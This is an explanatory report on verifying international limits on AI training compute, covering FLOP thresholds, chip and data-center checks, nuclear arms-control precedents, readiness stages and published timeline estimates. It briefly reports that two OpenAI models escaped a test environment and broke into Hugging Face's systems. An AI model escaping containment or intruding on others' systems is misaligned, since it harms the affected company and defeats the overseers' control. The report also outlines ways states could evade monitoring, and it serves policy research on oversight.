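# Verification research timelines and binding limits on AI development

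## What an AI limit is and how it would be checked

An international limit on AI development is a rule under which states agree not to build, or let companies on their territory build, AI systems beyond a stated size or of a stated kind. Governments have not yet adopted one, but researchers have drafted several. Most of the drafts borrow an assumption from nuclear arms control, that rival governments will accept a legally binding limit only if each can check that the other is keeping it, which is called verification. Verifying an AI limit would depend partly on devices that nobody has yet built or tested against a determined cheat, so anyone planning a limit has to decide whether to wait for them.

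### Training, inference and compute

Developers train an AI model by running example data through a program and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the output improves. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code. Both require a vast amount of simple arithmetic, done on specialized chips and measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. "Compute" means computing power used for AI. The compute a task uses is measured in FLOP, and a stock of compute is measured in chips. Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

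Proposals usually define the limit as a threshold in FLOP. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the most powerful models of that year were trained with roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name a figure. The lowest ban, at 10²⁴ FLOP, comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns against the early development of superintelligence. Under their plan, monitoring would begin at 10²² FLOP. Two other proposals would set the ban at 10²⁷ FLOP and require a license from 10²⁵.

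Ten thousand H100s at their rated speed perform 10¹⁹ operations a second, so they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours, 10²⁵ in twelve days and 10²⁷ in a little over three years. A cluster ten times larger would reach 10²⁷ in less than four months. Real training runs achieve only part of the rated speed, so they take longer. An inspector can hope to establish how many chips were used and how long they ran, and multiplying these by the rated speed gives an upper bound on the computation used in training. The two drafts with the 10²⁷ ban also cap speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations a second, equal to about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. In principle an inspector could check a speed cap by counting connected chips, without learning what they had computed.

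### Why the limits fall on hardware

AI progress depends on compute, algorithms and data. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that a durable halt would have to address all three, because advances in one can offset restrictions on another. Most draft limits still start with compute because outsiders can observe it. An algorithm is an idea or a few files of code that anyone with access can copy in minutes, whereas a large training run needs thousands of chips, buildings to hold them, and a lot of electricity, nearly all of which becomes heat. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts continuously and need cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square meters.

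A state can also withhold chips from a buyer, whereas nobody can recall a file once it has spread. Chips are countable, and they come from very few factories. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, notes that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Electricity is measurable too, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, prefer to account for chips, because power has so many other uses that tracking it would intrude on businesses with no connection to AI.

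This advantage shrinks as the threshold falls. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter shipping container that looks ordinary from the outside. Developers also keep finding algorithms that get more out of each operation, so a threshold that covers dangerous models today has to come down later to keep covering them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden sites to become much harder to find as it does. A FLOP figure is also a stand-in for what policymakers worry about, and Baker and colleagues warn that a rule on training operations may not capture an aim such as preventing harmful capabilities. For bans on certain AI research, Scher catalogs 28 candidate ways of checking compliance, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, but concedes that some are not ready for use.

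### Verification, monitoring and enforcement

Monitoring means observing what a party does, whether or not it has made an agreement. For example, Epoch AI, a research organization, catalogs the largest AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company documents, although the owners have made no commitments. Verification means gathering evidence of this kind and judging whether it shows that a party is keeping an agreement. This requires a commitment precise enough for others to tell when a party breaks it. Wasil and colleagues say a violation should be very likely to trigger a warning, and the warning should come before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage.

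Enforcement is the other parties' response to a violation, such as a sanction, an export ban or withdrawal from the deal. Nuclear diplomacy assigns verification and enforcement to separate institutions. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and refers apparent violations to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council, and the governments decide how to respond. Baker and colleagues adopt the same division, except for a few tools that do both. For example, a chip locked to run only approved work both demonstrates compliance and compels it. They also point out that verification need not catch the forbidden act itself, since a treaty can make obstructing inspectors a violation in its own right.

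### Two questions

Anyone who checks a compute limit has to determine whether the declared chips are being used as their owner declared and whether there are any undeclared chips.

Suppose a company declares 20,000 chips and states that all of them are running a finished model for customers. The statement could be false because the chips are training a new model. It could be true but incomplete, if a fifth of the chips switch to a secret training run at night. A different company might declare its work accurately and in full and still break the rules, for instance because the declared run exceeds the cap and the company hopes nobody will check the figures against it. All of these cases belong to the first question. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a post by an engineering firm that builds verification tools, gives an example of the kind of claim at issue: "This compute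 is only being used for inference and not training."

The second question concerns chips missing from the declarations. They might be in an unlisted hall of a known data center, at a separate secret site, or spread across many small sites that work together. Baker and colleagues cover the same ways to cheat but divide them into declared and undeclared uses, so they group the secret night shift on declared chips with the hidden sites.

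A regime needs to catch violations both on declared chips and in hidden data centers, because a violator needs only one gap. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations on declared chips but only 30% of hidden data centers, a rational violator builds a hidden data center, and the regime's overall chance of detection is about 30%. Baker and colleagues use this weakest-link rule to assess whole regimes, but they add that a violator could also stay just under the threshold for each check and combine the two amounts. To prevent this, they propose a buffer, such as setting each threshold at half the amount that the agreement forbids.

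Secrecy makes it hard to check what a chip computed, because the best evidence is the code, the data and the weights, which companies and states least want rivals to see. Designers of verification tools therefore aim for checks that take in a great deal of information but reveal only a pass or a fail. Hidden chips are another problem, because inspectors cannot visit a building they do not suspect exists. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals they compared put more effort into watching known facilities than into finding unknown ones, and they think the search for hidden capacity is the part most likely to fail as thresholds fall. They treat tracking new chips from the factory onwards as a separate task, because it keeps the hidden stock from growing.

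### Four families of tools

The methods that researchers have proposed fall into four families.

- Declarations and inspections: states and companies report their chips, sites and training runs, and inspectors visit to compare the reports with what they find.
- Workload checks from outside the chip: analysts use devices on a data center's cables or power supply to record its activity, and then test the declared work against that record, for example by running a sample of it again on trusted machines.
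- Mechanisms inside the chip: manufacturers build in functions that report a chip's use or location, or that block work without authorization.
- National intelligence: each state watches the other with its own satellites, intercepted signals and human sources, and needs no permission to do so.

Other researchers classify verification methods differently. Wasil and colleagues sort ten methods by whose cooperation they require: nobody's, the suspected state's, or the chipmakers'. Baker and colleagues describe six layers, each of which could in principle answer both questions on its own, so using several would provide redundancy. Three of these layers rely on people rather than devices: staff interviews, whistleblower programs, and intelligence work. Interviews fit naturally with inspections, while whistleblowers fit in two places, since an insider might report to an inspectorate or to a foreign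 government.

The families differ most in how far along they are. Baker and colleagues think methods based on people could give some assurance with little preparation, although how much would depend on how many people knew the secret and how loyal they were. They expect that a capable state could get around the technical methods, inside the chip and outside it, until researchers make substantial progress. One practical advantage of external devices is that engineers could attach them to chips already in use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a design that records traffic at the link between a data center and the outside world and leaves the individual chips alone. Built-in functions could reveal more about what a chip has done, but owners might have to replace chips that lack secure versions of them. The experts whom the UN Scientific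 Advisory Board consulted also did not agree that such functions could ever work between rival states.

### The verification gate

A verification gate is a condition in a treaty or roadmap that prevents a binding limit from starting until specified verification tools are ready. For example, the United States and China could sign a treaty that bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but only once both governments have certified three tools: a register of AI chips, a method of checking what declared data centers compute, and a way of searching for undeclared ones. Until then, the treaty would be in force, but each country could still train models of any size.

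Without the second article, the cap would bind from the start. The two governments would check on each other with existing tools, such as satellites, chip counts and visits to declared sites, and improve them over time. The argument for the gate is that a state that keeps the cap while its rival secretly breaks it may fall behind in a technology both regard as decisive. But the gate delays the cap while the tools are developed, and either government can prolong the delay by declining to certify. This is easier to do because how much certainty is enough is partly a political judgment.

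Some agreements need verification but involve no cap. *Proving the Negative*, published in War on the Rocks, works through a US-China deal in which each side must declare any training run above a set amount of computation in advance and allow the other to monitor it. Both could keep building larger models, but each would have warning of the other's progress. The article calls this a weaker bargain than a cap on capabilities. This deal could also be gated on verification, though less would be at stake if a check failed, because a state that complied would not have held back its own training.

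### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Verification was mainly a subject for specialists until the summer of 2026, when the AI industry's own staff publicly called for it. On July 28 employees of the leading developers published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development meant AI systems doing the research that produces their successors, at a speed that might outrun human understanding or control. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatures just after publication, and the programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,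 signed the statement, and both companies endorsed it.

The signatories described a problem relevant to verification, which is that competition deters any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not use the word "verification" or ask anyone to slow down at once. Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that experts said the companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every developer to the same rules at the same time. The timing also mattered, because the request came days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

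Some people who are unsure about a limit still support developing the tools to check one. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues responded to the letter from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. They were not certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh its downsides, but they recommended developing verification technology faster so that parties who distrust each other could make agreements if they later wanted them.

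Governments are at an earlier stage. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), published in mid-November, cites Reuters as reporting that in September senior US and Chinese officials had discussed an emergency channel for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but that it was not yet operating.

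## How much certainty counts as adequate verification

Verification is adequate when it is good enough for a government to accept an agreement despite the remaining doubt. Governments have signed arms treaties knowing that some violations might go undetected. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why this can be rational, using a model in which one state might arm in secret while another watches. Monitoring only has to make cheating not worth the risk. It can do that even when detection is far from certain, because a state caught cheating loses the benefits it would have kept by complying.

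In any one period, a secret effort to arm succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other side detects it with probability τ. Success reveals itself, so the cheat loses the deal with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). Let S be the most that the other side can offer for compliance, G the advantage of arming successfully over getting caught, and k the cost of trying. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, cheating does not pay when

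[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Suppose that S is 5, G is 20 and an attempt takes almost no resources. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, the other side needs to detect it one time in three. If the chance of success is 20%, it needs to detect it three times in four. The required detection rate also rises with G, the size of the prize, which is why a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban on all of them. Governments that expect a secretly trained AI model to arrive quickly and prove decisive will therefore want their inspectors to have a high detection rate.

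### The four parts of the standard

A government that calls verification adequate has decided, explicitly or not, how large a violation the checks must catch, how likely they must be to catch it, how soon they must do so, and how many false alarms it will accept.

The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 illustrate the first judgment. They limited the size and total tonnage of the great powers' large warships, without inspections. Spies could miss small excesses, and the British Admiralty accepted this because "large excess would be readily detected". The equivalent threshold for AI is the smallest secret training run that would matter. Negotiators would have to decide how to count a run that a state splits across several sites, and how often to revise this threshold as algorithms improve.

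A probability of detection means little unless it specifies the size of the training run, since larger runs leave more traces. It also needs a deadline. Battleships took years to build, which gave rivals plenty of time to notice and respond, but a twelve-day training run could begin and end between two quarterly inspections. In his War on the Rocks article on a US-China deal to declare large training runs, Mark Daley, a professor at Canada's Western University, points out that a regime that finds a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information rather than warning.

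False alarms get less attention. Coe and Vaynman leave them out of their main model and argue that a modest rate would not change the results much. A high rate would, because a state that might be punished anyway has less reason to comply. If inspectors tested 2,000 workloads a year and the test wrongly flagged 1% of the honest ones, there would be about twenty false alarms a year to resolve, probably by asking for more access. Inspectors could make the test less sensitive, but then they would miss more real violations.

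### Three inspections or seven

The negotiations for a nuclear test ban broke down over this last problem. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and inspectors had to visit the site to settle a doubtful signal. The usual account, which Daley follows, is that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The diplomatic record supports those figures, but they were one stage in a longer negotiation.

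An earlier attempt to avoid the issue had already failed. In September 1961, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, President Kennedy and British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan proposed banning only atmospheric tests, which would need no inspections. The Soviet Union, which had just resumed atmospheric testing, said it would accept only a comprehensive ban.

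Khrushchev accepted the principle of inspections in a letter of December 19, 1962, and Kennedy replied on December 28. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, wrote that the United States had cut its request from between twelve and twenty inspections a year to between eight and ten, and had hoped the Soviets would make an equivalent move from their figure of two or three. He also corrected Khrushchev's belief that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said the United States might accept two to four. Dean told Kennedy that he had mentioned only eight to ten.

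The letter covers more than the quota. Khrushchev wanted to confine inspections to earthquake zones, whereas Kennedy thought a tremor in an area that rarely had earthquakes would be the most suspicious kind. Khrushchev offered three sites for unmanned seismic stations, but Kennedy thought they would do little to identify earthquakes because all three were outside the most active zones. Kennedy also promised to accept reasonable precautions against inspectors spying on the way to a site. On the same day, however, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that the two sides now differed only on the number of inspections, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, December 28, between Dobrynin and Harriman*, a State Department note.

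Khrushchev answered on January 7 that he still thought inspection unnecessary and had agreed to two or three visits only to reach a deal. By April the Western figure had fallen again. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, gave the earlier Western demand as at least seven visits a year and, citing unnamed sources, the new offer as thirty over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. If that was right, the gap had shrunk to one or two visits a year.

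The Soviet side then withdrew its own offer. On July 2 Khrushchev proposed a ban covering the atmosphere, space and under water, which avoided the inspection question, as the Arms Control Association notes. Two weeks later he told Harriman that he would not accept even one inspection, though he still agreed to the unmanned stations (Office of the Historian, *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*). Negotiators reached agreement on July 25 after twelve days of talks. The Limited Test Ban Treaty ended superpower tests in the atmosphere but left out underground tests, which became routine. The National Security Archive, a research center that publishes declassified documents, regards this as a deeper failure behind the treaty's success.

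So the gap between three and seven inspections did not by itself prevent the comprehensive ban. But the record supports Daley's main point that neither number was a technical finding. Kennedy presented eight to ten as a concession that deserved a matching one, and Khrushchev presented two or three as a favor.

### Adequacy as a political judgment

Daley takes this point from the arms control scholar Nancy Gallagher, whose history of nuclear verification shows how governments came to call some arrangements adequate and others not. As Daley summarizes her account, technical evidence about detection limits, the cost of evasion, and false alarm rates narrows the range of reasonable positions. Politicians then decide how much risk to tolerate within that range.

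Politicians can also exploit real uncertainty. A state could muffle an underground test by exploding the bomb in a large enough cavity, which is called cavity decoupling. The physics was sound, but nobody knew how well it would work in practice, because that depended on the rock, how hard it was to dig and seal the cavity, and what other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a comprehensive test ban chose the assumptions most favorable to a cheat and argued that any remaining possibility of cheating ruled out a ban. Supporters stressed how hard the trick would be and what a state would risk if it got caught. Both sides made technical claims, but neither side's standard for adequate verification followed from them.

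Uppsala University (2026) compared verification across arms control agreements and found only partial support for the idea that governments ask for more certainty where the weapon is more dangerous. The pattern was clearer in how many compliance mechanisms an agreement contained than in how intrusive its inspections were.

Opponents of an AI limit can make the same argument by saying that a state might spread a training run across a hundred shipping containers in different cities. Engineers can estimate how much slower such a run would be, what it would cost and how many people would have to keep the secret, but they cannot say whether a 5% chance of missing the run is acceptable. Daley expects some such demands to expose real defects and others to be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". A written four-part standard would help to tell them apart, since the objector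 would have to say which number in the standard the scenario violates.

Coe and Vaynman argue that hawks are hard to satisfy because each side refuses the access that would satisfy them, and that this refusal is often rational. They doubt that domestic politics is the underlying problem.

### Access that reassures also exposes

An inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden weapons also learns how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. A deal must allow enough access that a state would not gain by cheating, but not so much that the watching state would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the deal. If no level of access meets both conditions, the two states go on arming.

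Iraq in the 1990s is their starkest case. Inspectors looking for banned weapons needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the Special Security Office, which hid the weapons programs. The same office guarded Saddam, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed inspections at those sites even after it had suspended its programs, and the United States mostly took the obstruction as proof of guilt.

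The negotiations that produced the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 went better. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realized it could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would see American stealth technology and industrial processes. It later suggested monitoring a single missile factory with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type and revealed nothing technical about the others. Both sides signed the treaty knowing that the Soviet Union could hide some violations under this arrangement.

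### Where data centers fall

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) sorted 24 kinds of armament by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which affects how much an inspector might learn about other things.

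| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: limits with few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: limits that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Production of nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, biotechnology, satellites since 1970: a "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

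The only agreement in the dead zone was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no working verification system. Vaynman and Volpe also place AI in the dead zone and expect attempts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". They suggest that states limit behavior instead, but admit that a violation would then be discovered only after the damage was done.

They were writing about military AI systems, though, and their data exclude components such as microprocessors. Data centers do not fit neatly into any one cell. A large one is easy to spot from outside, but it is hard to tell what its chips are doing, because an operator can switch from permitted to forbidden work by loading a different program. Integration is also high. Daley notes that one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. An enrichment plant can also make either fuel or bomb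 material, but inspectors there learn little about the rest of a country's forces, so the nuclear model transfers badly.

A cap on the number of chips at known sites therefore resembles the naval treaties, while a cap on what those chips compute is much closer to the dead zone. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US defense think tank, objects more broadly that applying "count-and-cap verification logic" to a general-purpose technology is a category error. That objection is stronger against limits on AI itself than against limits on chips, which inspectors can count.

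Technologies can also move between cells. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, when Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. Within a few years the missiles were in silos and the space rockets looked different from them, and Washington stopped demanding inspections. States could try to create a similar separation in AI, for example by confining large training runs to designated sites, though this would place some burden on the companies that now run everything on the same chips.

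### Whether better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley argues that better monitoring can leave less room for agreement, because each side's reaction to it provokes the other.

1. The monitored state worries about what a rival could infer from the data it hands over. Even a series of totals might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and the rival can store the data and analyze it later with better AI.
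2. The monitored state hands over less data, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying.
3. The rival turns to stronger analysis. This recovers some ability to detect cheating, but it also makes the leakage harder to limit, so the monitored state assumes the worst and the rival asks for more access.
4. Domestic opponents on the monitoring side cite the remaining doubt and demand a higher standard. Meeting it takes more intrusive checks, and the fear of spying grows.

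Privacy-preserving design mainly addresses the initial worry. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes equipment that would check the work of existing data centers while protecting their secrets. If such equipment disclosed only a pass or a fail, the monitored state would have less reason to withhold data, and the missile-factory sensor is a precedent for that. But a cryptographic protocol limits only what its own messages reveal, and a rival could still combine those messages with satellite images, power records and hiring patterns.

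The design also does not address hidden sites. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online discussion of the draft, a reader objected that the scheme fails if a government can build data centers the verifier does not know about. The respondent agreed but considered the problem out of scope and more political than technical. Domestic opponents could accept every claim about the equipment and still refuse to sign because there might be hidden data centers.

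Some history points against Daley's loop. Kennedy wanted seismic stations in the earthquake zones because they would identify some tremors as natural and leave fewer suspicious ones, so better instruments would have reduced the need for visits. Coe and Vaynman credit spy satellites with making the first US-Soviet limits on strategic missiles possible in 1972. Vaynman and Volpe instead give most of the credit to the visible separation of missiles from space rockets, but in neither account did better surveillance make a deal harder. Satellites need no cooperation, though, so the other side cannot respond by handing over less. Daley's loop applies to data that a state must agree to provide, and checks on AI workloads would rely mostly on such data. He argues for the loop without citing a negotiation that it ruined, and it is best read as a warning about what could happen.

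Daley proposes two remedies, which he expects to slow the loop but not end it. He calls the first filterability. Designers would separate the answer to the compliance question from everything else a monitor could learn, and the inspected state could check what the monitor had collected, kept and passed on. Designers would also test how much leaks when a monitor asks repeatedly or combines the answers with other data. Researchers have measured and reduced such leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture whether their methods would work against a hostile state.

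The other remedy is to test doubts under rules that both sides accept beforehand. The two sides would agree which evasions to try, disclose who funded the tests, have independent teams repeat them, and publish the range of uncertainty but not details that would help someone cheat. A panel with security clearances would handle the sensitive parts. Daley's precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing ideas that later went into the monitoring system for a comprehensive test ban. If a panel like this had tested cavity decoupling early, opponents would have found it harder to rely on the most generous assumptions. They could still have rejected the panel, or accepted its figures and called the risk too high.

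Both remedies assume that governments want an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from a University of Pennsylvania research center, puts the question of whether they do ahead of any technical one, and Daley concedes that a country which expects a lasting lead in AI would have little reason to accept monitoring. Such a country can avoid refusing openly by asking for a standard of proof that no inspection agency could meet.

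## What "ready" means, and published estimates for a whole regime

Once governments decide how certain their checks must be, they need to know when the tools will meet that standard. Published estimates range from now to several years away, and much of the difference comes from how they define "ready". An engineer may call a device ready when it works in the laboratory, while a defense ministry would want its own experts to have tried and failed to fool the device, the rival government to have agreed to install it, and the device to be running in every data center the agreement covers.

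### Five stages of readiness

A verification tool passes through five stages before a treaty can depend on it.

1. Design: researchers have described how the tool would work and how a cheat might attack it.
2. Laboratory demonstration: a prototype does the job on real equipment, with nobody trying to defeat it.
3. Hostile test: an expert team with money, time and full access tries to defeat the tool and fails. Security engineers call this red teaming.
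4. Acceptance by both rivals: each government believes that the tool would catch the other side cheating and would not spy on its own data centers.
5. Installation at scale: the tool is running in enough places to cover the agreement.

The order can vary. Two governments could design a device together and settle early on much of the question of whether they will accept it, and a tool that fails its hostile test goes back to the designers.

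A security technology that works in a demonstration may still fail against an attacker. Confidential Computing, a security feature of some AI chips, lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has already used it in a pilot with the developer Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run safety tests confidentially. But Baker and colleagues expect attackers to be able to break current versions. They note that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a related Intel security component that held a high security certification. Location checks are also vulnerable. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026), a chip can show roughly where it is by exchanging timed signals with several servers, but a well-resourced attacker could extract the chip's secret key and fake its location.

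Hurrying through one stage can also lengthen the next. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a participant's account of a two-day workshop in Berkeley, describes about 40 people discussing how to build small demonstrations of a network tap from off-the-shelf parts. Programmable network cards are easier to experiment with, but chips with reconfigurable circuits offer better security. A team that picks the network cards will have something to show sooner, but may have to rebuild it before inviting anyone to attack it. The participants also found almost nobody in mainland China working on AI verification for treaties, which bears on acceptance by both rivals.

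Suppose a network tap works in a laboratory in spring 2027 and a hostile team breaks it that autumn. A redesigned version survives a second attack in late 2028, both governments accept it in 2029, and technicians finish installing it in 2031. The tap was ready in 2027 by the standard of the engineer who built the prototype, but not until 2031 by the standard of an arms control official.

Estimates that verification is ready "now" usually refer to the design stage. The forum post *If you can't trust then verify* restates Cankaya's draft protocol for checking data centers, partly so that its writer can point to it and say "we could stop racing ahead, any time we wanted to". The draft makes an agreement easier to imagine, but it does not provide equipment that either government could install.

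### The Oxford estimate

The best-known estimate for a complete regime comes from *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), written by a team of 27 led by University of Oxford researchers. The paper concludes that states could verify rules on AI development and use in data centers "within a few years if serious efforts are made toward that goal". It estimates that states could already check a project that pools their AI resources. After five years of serious effort, they could also check rules on data-center computations and might be able to check a system for detecting AI emergencies, neither of which they can do today. Limits on AI-enabled weapons would still be hard to check.

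To verify data-center rules, the parties would have to build two things. One is a set of narrow-purpose devices on the networks of every data center that the agreement covers. The other is a neutral data center that both sides build, inspect and guard together, where computers can examine secrets without showing them to anyone. The scheme would work as follows:

1. The devices compute a cryptographic commitment for all the data that passes through them, including code and model weights. A commitment is a short string calculated from the data. It does not reveal the data, but anyone who later sees the data can confirm that it matches the string.
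2. The data center's owner sends the original data to the neutral site, where computers recalculate the string. If the owner has substituted other data, the strings will differ.
3. The neutral computers run the other side's tests, such as whether the code trained a model above the cap, and release only the results.

Inspectors would also have to examine the hardware at each site and monitor it afterward, because a cable that bypassed the devices would carry unrecorded data. In a second version of the scheme, chips that already have Confidential Computing would produce the commitments themselves. This version needs no new network devices but still needs the neutral data center. The team suggests running both versions, so that a flaw in one would not disable the other.

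Harack and colleagues make four pessimistic assumptions so that their conclusions will hold even under bad conditions. They assume that developers can split training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work. These assumptions make the checks harder to design, but they don't make the schedule pessimistic, because the team also assumes that governments will work hard on the problem.

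The schedule is the least developed part of the argument. The team thinks engineers might design, build and deploy external devices in as little as several months, whereas new functions inside chips would need several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI hardware. But it reports many unanswered questions about how long the network version would take to deploy at scale. It also lists a roadmap for the neutral data center, one of the two main components, among the research still to do. "A few years" is therefore a judgment about the whole problem rather than a sum of estimates for individual tasks.

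The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which produced the work, says slightly more cautiously in its own summary that a scalable system "may take a few years of intense effort". It also doubts that industry would reach the necessary level of security without governments.

### From a lead time to a date

"A few years" is how long the work would take once it began, so a calendar date depends on when it starts. There is little sign that serious effort, in the Oxford team's sense, has started. Analysts at the Institute for Progress (IFP) judged in August 2026 that verification technologies were not mature and that most of the promising ones had not become working prototypes. By "some optimistic measures", they wrote, barely 50 people worldwide were working on the technical side of the problem, and no organization was responsible for making sure the tools could be deployed if governments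 needed them soon.

The Oxford estimate therefore does not imply that the tools will be ready by 2028. If serious work began in January 2027, it would end at the start of 2030 if it took three years and at the start of 2032 if it took five. IFP notes that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have given 2028 as their estimate for fully automating AI research, the development that the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories wanted to be able to slow. Those leaders have a commercial interest in the outcome, and IFP adds that current data do not show when full automation will come. IFP also cites a simple model from the research organization METR that forecasts that more than 99% of AI research tasks will be automated in 2032. On either forecast, tools that take five years from January 2027 would not be ready before the automation they are meant to help control.

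A delayed start also makes the job bigger. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that the computation used to train leading models has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. If that continued through three years of development, the largest training runs would be 64 times as large by the end, and a tap or sampling method designed for first-year clusters might not handle them.

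The Oxford estimate is also conditional. Harack and colleagues write that without political will, AI computations "will remain largely unverifiable". An unconditional forecast would have to include the chance that governments make the effort. For example, if there were a 25% chance that they begin serious work by 2028, and an 80% chance that such work would succeed within three years, the chance of a working regime by the end of 2031 through that route would be 20%. People who quote the 80% and the 20% may therefore agree about the engineering.

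### The six-layer report

Baker and colleagues published their report in July 2025. Its main text gives an order of work but doesn't say how many years the work would take. Its six layers are security features inside chips, network taps, analog sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Because each layer could work without the others, states could add them as they became ready.

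The layers that rely on people could come first because they need little preparation, but they may weaken over time. They depend on many people knowing what a developer is doing. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft staff, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. If AI systems take over most of the research, fewer people will be able to report a secret project, though some would remain, such as managers and data center technicians. A government that plans to rely on informants until the devices are ready should not assume that informants will be as useful in 2030 as they are now.

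External devices could follow, because engineers can attach them to existing chips. Baker and colleagues think they suit the early years of a regime, when inspectors can tolerate fairly large errors. As algorithms improve, a small amount of hidden computation becomes more dangerous, so measurement errors matter more. Installation could be slow because precise checks might need one device per chip. Baker and colleagues cite estimates that Nvidia shipped about 500,000 H100s in 2023 and would ship 1.5 to 2 million in 2024. Using one device per server rack would require fewer devices but produce larger errors.

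Built-in chip functions would probably be ready last if existing ones proved too weak, since states might have to replace millions of chips. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues allow that current functions might be secure enough, which would make them ready much sooner, but only testing by people trying to break them could establish this.

Baker and colleagues recommend the same sequence for all the technical layers: initial development and pilot programs, then attacks by world-class experts, then manufacturing and adoption. They reason that expert attackers and chip manufacturers have little time to spare, so researchers should not approach them with immature designs. The sequence covers four of the five stages but leaves out acceptance by both rivals, which they treat as part of the design problem. They propose open designs that both sides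 would vet, and perhaps develop jointly.

Their conclusions apply to large violations, which they define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. A regime could be ready to detect violations of that size and still miss a forbidden project that used a few hundred chips.

### The estimates side by side

| Source | Date | Estimate for a regime | Stage | Condition | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
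| Harack and colleagues | 2025 | "A few years" for rules on data-center computations | Installation at scale | Serious effort and political will | Technical analysis and the team's judgment |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Undated | "A few years" | A scalable system | Intense effort, not by industry alone | Summary of the same group's work |
| Baker and colleagues | July 2025 | People-based layers on short notice; technical layers after substantial research | Hostile test, then manufacturing | Funding, pilots and expert attacks | Literature review and 18 interviews |
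| IFP | August 2026 | Today, probably only with intrusive steps such as mass inspections or data-center shutdowns | Mostly design, few prototypes | Targeted checks need a public-private research program | Policy analysis |
| *If you can't trust then verify* | Undated | "Any time we wanted to" | Design | Willing governments | Cankaya's draft protocol |

The rows conflict less than they seem to because IFP describes what governments could do with the tools available in August 2026, while the Oxford team describes what they could do after years of work that had not begun. Baker and colleagues' view that whistleblower programs need little preparation is also compatible with IFP's, since IFP is discussing agreements reliable enough for rival states.

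### How far to trust them

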